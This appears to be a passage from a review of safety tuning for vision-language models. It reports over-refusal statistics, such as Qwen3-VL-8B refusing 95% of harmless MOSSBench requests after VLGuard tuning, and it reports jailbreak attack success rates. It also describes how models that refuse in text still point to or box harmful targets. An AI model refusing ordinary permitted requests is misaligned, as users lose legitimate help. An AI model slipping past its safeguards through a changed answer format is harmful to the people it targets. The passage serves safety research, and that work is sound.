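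The highest published refusal rate for harmless requests after safety tuning comes from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that can look unsafe, the model originally refused 21.0% of requests. It refused 95.0% after tuning on VLGuard and 64.0% after tuning on another safety dataset, Think in Safety. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites these results from Rong and colleagues. It is hard to tell whether VLGuard itself or the training recipe caused such a large increase without knowing how much ordinary data went into the tuning.

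A different test gives a much lower figure for a closely related model. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than ReGap, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 9.0% of requests in MM-Vet after VLGuard tuning. MM-Vet consists of ordinary visual questions, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. The two results can both be right, but the 9.0% figure is little guide to how often the model would refuse harmless questions that mention drugs or weapons.

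Deng and colleagues compared VLGuard and SPA-VL on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each response for safety and helpfulness, and counted a response as a success only if it got the top safety score and at least 2 out of 3 for helpfulness.

| Test | No further tuning | VLGuard | SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe (safe and helpful) | 43.9% | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| MOSSBench (safe and helpful) | 29.3% | 8.0% | 36.3% |
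| MM-SafetyBench (safe and helpful) | 30.3% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| General visual skill | 53.3 | 39.8 | 50.0 |

A flat refusal can be safe and still fail MM-SafetyBench for being unhelpful, so VLGuard's 0.3% there doesn't mean that the model gave harmful answers. Its 8.0% on MOSSBench is more worrying, because those requests deserve an answer. That result agrees with the high refusal rate reported by Rong and colleagues. VLGuard also lowered this model's visual skill by 13.5 points, whereas Zong and colleagues found no loss in their tests on LLaVA-1.5.

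One possible reason is that Qwen3-VL was already much safer than LLaVA-1.5. Training it on VLGuard's short, uniform refusals could add little protection while replacing more careful answers it had already learned. Nobody has tested this directly. SPA-VL did better on both counts, perhaps because its preferred responses can explain a risk or suggest an alternative.

### Does text-only safety training carry over to images?

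Text examples are easier to collect than image examples and take less compute to train on, so developers would save a lot if text alone were enough to make a VLM safe. Three studies trained VLMs for safety with only text and reached different conclusions about whether it is enough. The text tests differ between rows, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Study | Text-only training | ASR on text | ASR with images |
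|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Unlearning, SafeRLHF data | 16.2% → 6.0% | 75.7% → 7.5% (Jailbreak in Pieces), 37.5% → 1.8% (JailbreakV) |
| Lee and colleagues | Preferences, SafeRLHF data | 64.7% → 40.9% | 95.4% → 90.8% (average of three tests) |
| Zong and colleagues | Example answers | 6.5% → 0.0% | 90.4% → 87.0% (FigStep) |

The most optimistic result comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They argue that text-only training should carry over because all inputs pass through the language model in the end. They trained only the language model in LLaVA-1.5, with LoRA, to reduce

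L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_ordinary

- L_harm is the usual loss on a harmful answer. The minus sign means that training makes such answers less likely.
- L_refuse is the loss on a fixed reply to the same request, such as "I cannot assist with this".
- L_ordinary measures how far the model's probabilities on harmless questions have moved from those of the original model.

The method worked equally well on LLaVA-1.6, where the ASR on Jailbreak in Pieces fell from 54.9% to 2.1%.

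Lee and colleagues also took their text from SafeRLHF, so the data source can't explain why their model remained unsafe with images. One difference is that they trained with DPO, in which the preferred response need not be a refusal, whereas unlearning directly makes harmful answers less likely and trains an explicit refusal for each request. Their DPO training also had a weaker effect on text, so there was less improvement to carry over to images.

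But weak training can't be the whole explanation. In Zong and colleagues' study, training on text-only examples eliminated harmful answers to direct text requests, yet the model still answered 87.0% of FigStep's requests and 85.1% of VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images.

The image tests matter at least as much. JailbreakV's text is usually recognizably harmful without the image. Jailbreak in Pieces relies more on pictures, but some of its text is also suspicious, such as a request for how to get the pictured objects onto a plane and escape undetected. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench have mild text, and Lee and colleagues found almost no improvement on either. Text-only training may therefore carry over when the text accompanying an image suggests wrongdoing, but much less when only the image does.

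The base model probably matters as well. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on VLSBench, where only the picture makes the harm clear, text-only training helped Qwen2-VL far more than it helped LLaVA.

Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that training on images adds no benefit, but their comparison doesn't establish this. Their unlearning with images used only FigStep, a small and narrow set. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on JailbreakV's more varied image examples, the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces fell to 7.9%, almost the same as with text-only unlearning. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images. Training on text alone is much faster, though, taking 2.2 hours compared with about 14.

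Accuracy on ordinary visual questions stayed at about 68% after text-only unlearning. The main experiments include no harmless requests that look alarming, so the low attack success rate could partly come from the model refusing more requests in general. A fair test would apply each of the three kinds of training to the same VLM, using the same text, and evaluate the resulting models on FigStep, VLSBench and MOSSBench.

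### Training without examples of refusals

If models learn surface cues from refusals, one response is to leave refusals out of the training data. Yang, Yang and colleagues did this using images of threatening scenes. They had GPT-4o-mini turn abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous laboratories, warning signs and surveillance rooms, then generated 700 images from the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini also wrote factual answers to neutral questions about each image, such as "What does this image show?" The resulting 4,200 examples contain no harmful requests and no refusals.

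| Model | Average ASR, no defence | VLGuard | Threat images | Ordinary requests refused, VLGuard | Threat images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7% | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.7% | 1.8% |

Training on threat images reduced harmful answers as much as VLGuard did, on average across FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and requests from SPA-VL. The models trained on threat images also refused far fewer of MM-Vet's ordinary questions than those trained on VLGuard. The refusal comparison leaves out the untuned models, so it doesn't show how many refusals the training added.

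This result is surprising because training on harmless questions and answers usually weakens refusals. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a self-fulfilling effect, in which a model that is repeatedly exposed to danger becomes more vigilant. They found an internal feature that was more active after training. Adding it to the original model lowered the ASR, and removing it from the trained model raised the ASR. These findings support the claim that the model changed internally, but not the claim that threatening images caused the change.

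Yang and colleagues compared training on threat images with training on text-only safety data and on a mixture of both, and the images alone did best. They did not run the obvious control, the same training with pleasant images. They suggest that text training leaves the visual pathway unchanged, but their image training also froze the vision encoder and updated only the language model. The safety effect might also come partly from GPT-4o-mini's caution, carried over in the training answers it wrote. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with stronger models, the effect shrank, which they attribute to vaguer image descriptions. But the stronger models also wrote the answers, so the change in either the descriptions or the answers could explain the smaller effect.

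Deng and colleagues avoid fixed refusals in another way. They start with two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a frozen teacher and a student. Only the teacher sees notes on what the image and request reveal about the user's purpose, including what remains uncertain. The student writes a response without the notes, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's:

L = (1/n) Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

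The response has n tokens, qₜ and pₜ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token t, and KL measures how much the two differ. After training, the student works without notes.

Training on 1,447 such examples and 2,500 ordinary conversations raised the share of responses that were both safe and helpful from 43.9% to 53.5% on SIUO and HoliSafe, and from 29.3% to 37.0% on MOSSBench. The visual score rose slightly, from 53.3 to 54.5, but fell to 46.1 without the ordinary conversations, while most of the safety gain remained. When the researchers gave the teacher notes from other requests, success on SIUO and HoliSafe was only 43.6%, so the gain there depended on notes about the right input. Even with this method, nearly half of the responses to combined harm were unsafe or unhelpful.

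### When the answer is a point or a box

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in one form of answer may not refuse them in another. Many recent VLMs can mark an object in an image with a point or a box, which a robot or a program can then act on. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair use the same image and question, but one asks for an answer in text and the other for a location in the image. In one pair, the question is which group of people in a street scene uses drugs. A model declined to answer in text, but drew a box around some of the people when asked for a location.

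Across five models, the average refusal rates were:

| Kind of harm | Answer in text | Point or box |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused less often when asked for a location. The judge counted an empty or clearly irrelevant box as a refusal, so the true refusal rates may be lower. The gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on direct harm, where the refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 74.1%. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning favored refusing in 64.5% of the bias cases, but the model then marked a target in over 99% of them. System prompts with instructions to refuse helped some models but didn't close the gap.

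Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of only 120 refusals, mostly of requests for a location, and many more harmless examples. To see which part mattered, they repeated the training without the location-based safety examples, then without the text-based ones.

| Safety examples in training | Direct harm refused, text | Direct harm refused, location | MOSSBench requests refused |
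|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Both forms | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |
| Text answers only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |

Safety training with text answers made the model refuse more often in text but less often when asked for a location. Safety training with location answers made it refuse more often in both cases. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the location-only training data had 100 refusals and the text-only data had 20, but 20 were enough to raise refusals in text. Pointing accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at about 65% with both kinds of training.

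The harmless examples also had to match the form of the requested answer. Without harmless examples in text form, the model refused 55.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, which ask for text. It refused every harmless location request in the bias test when the harmless examples that resemble harmful requests were left out.
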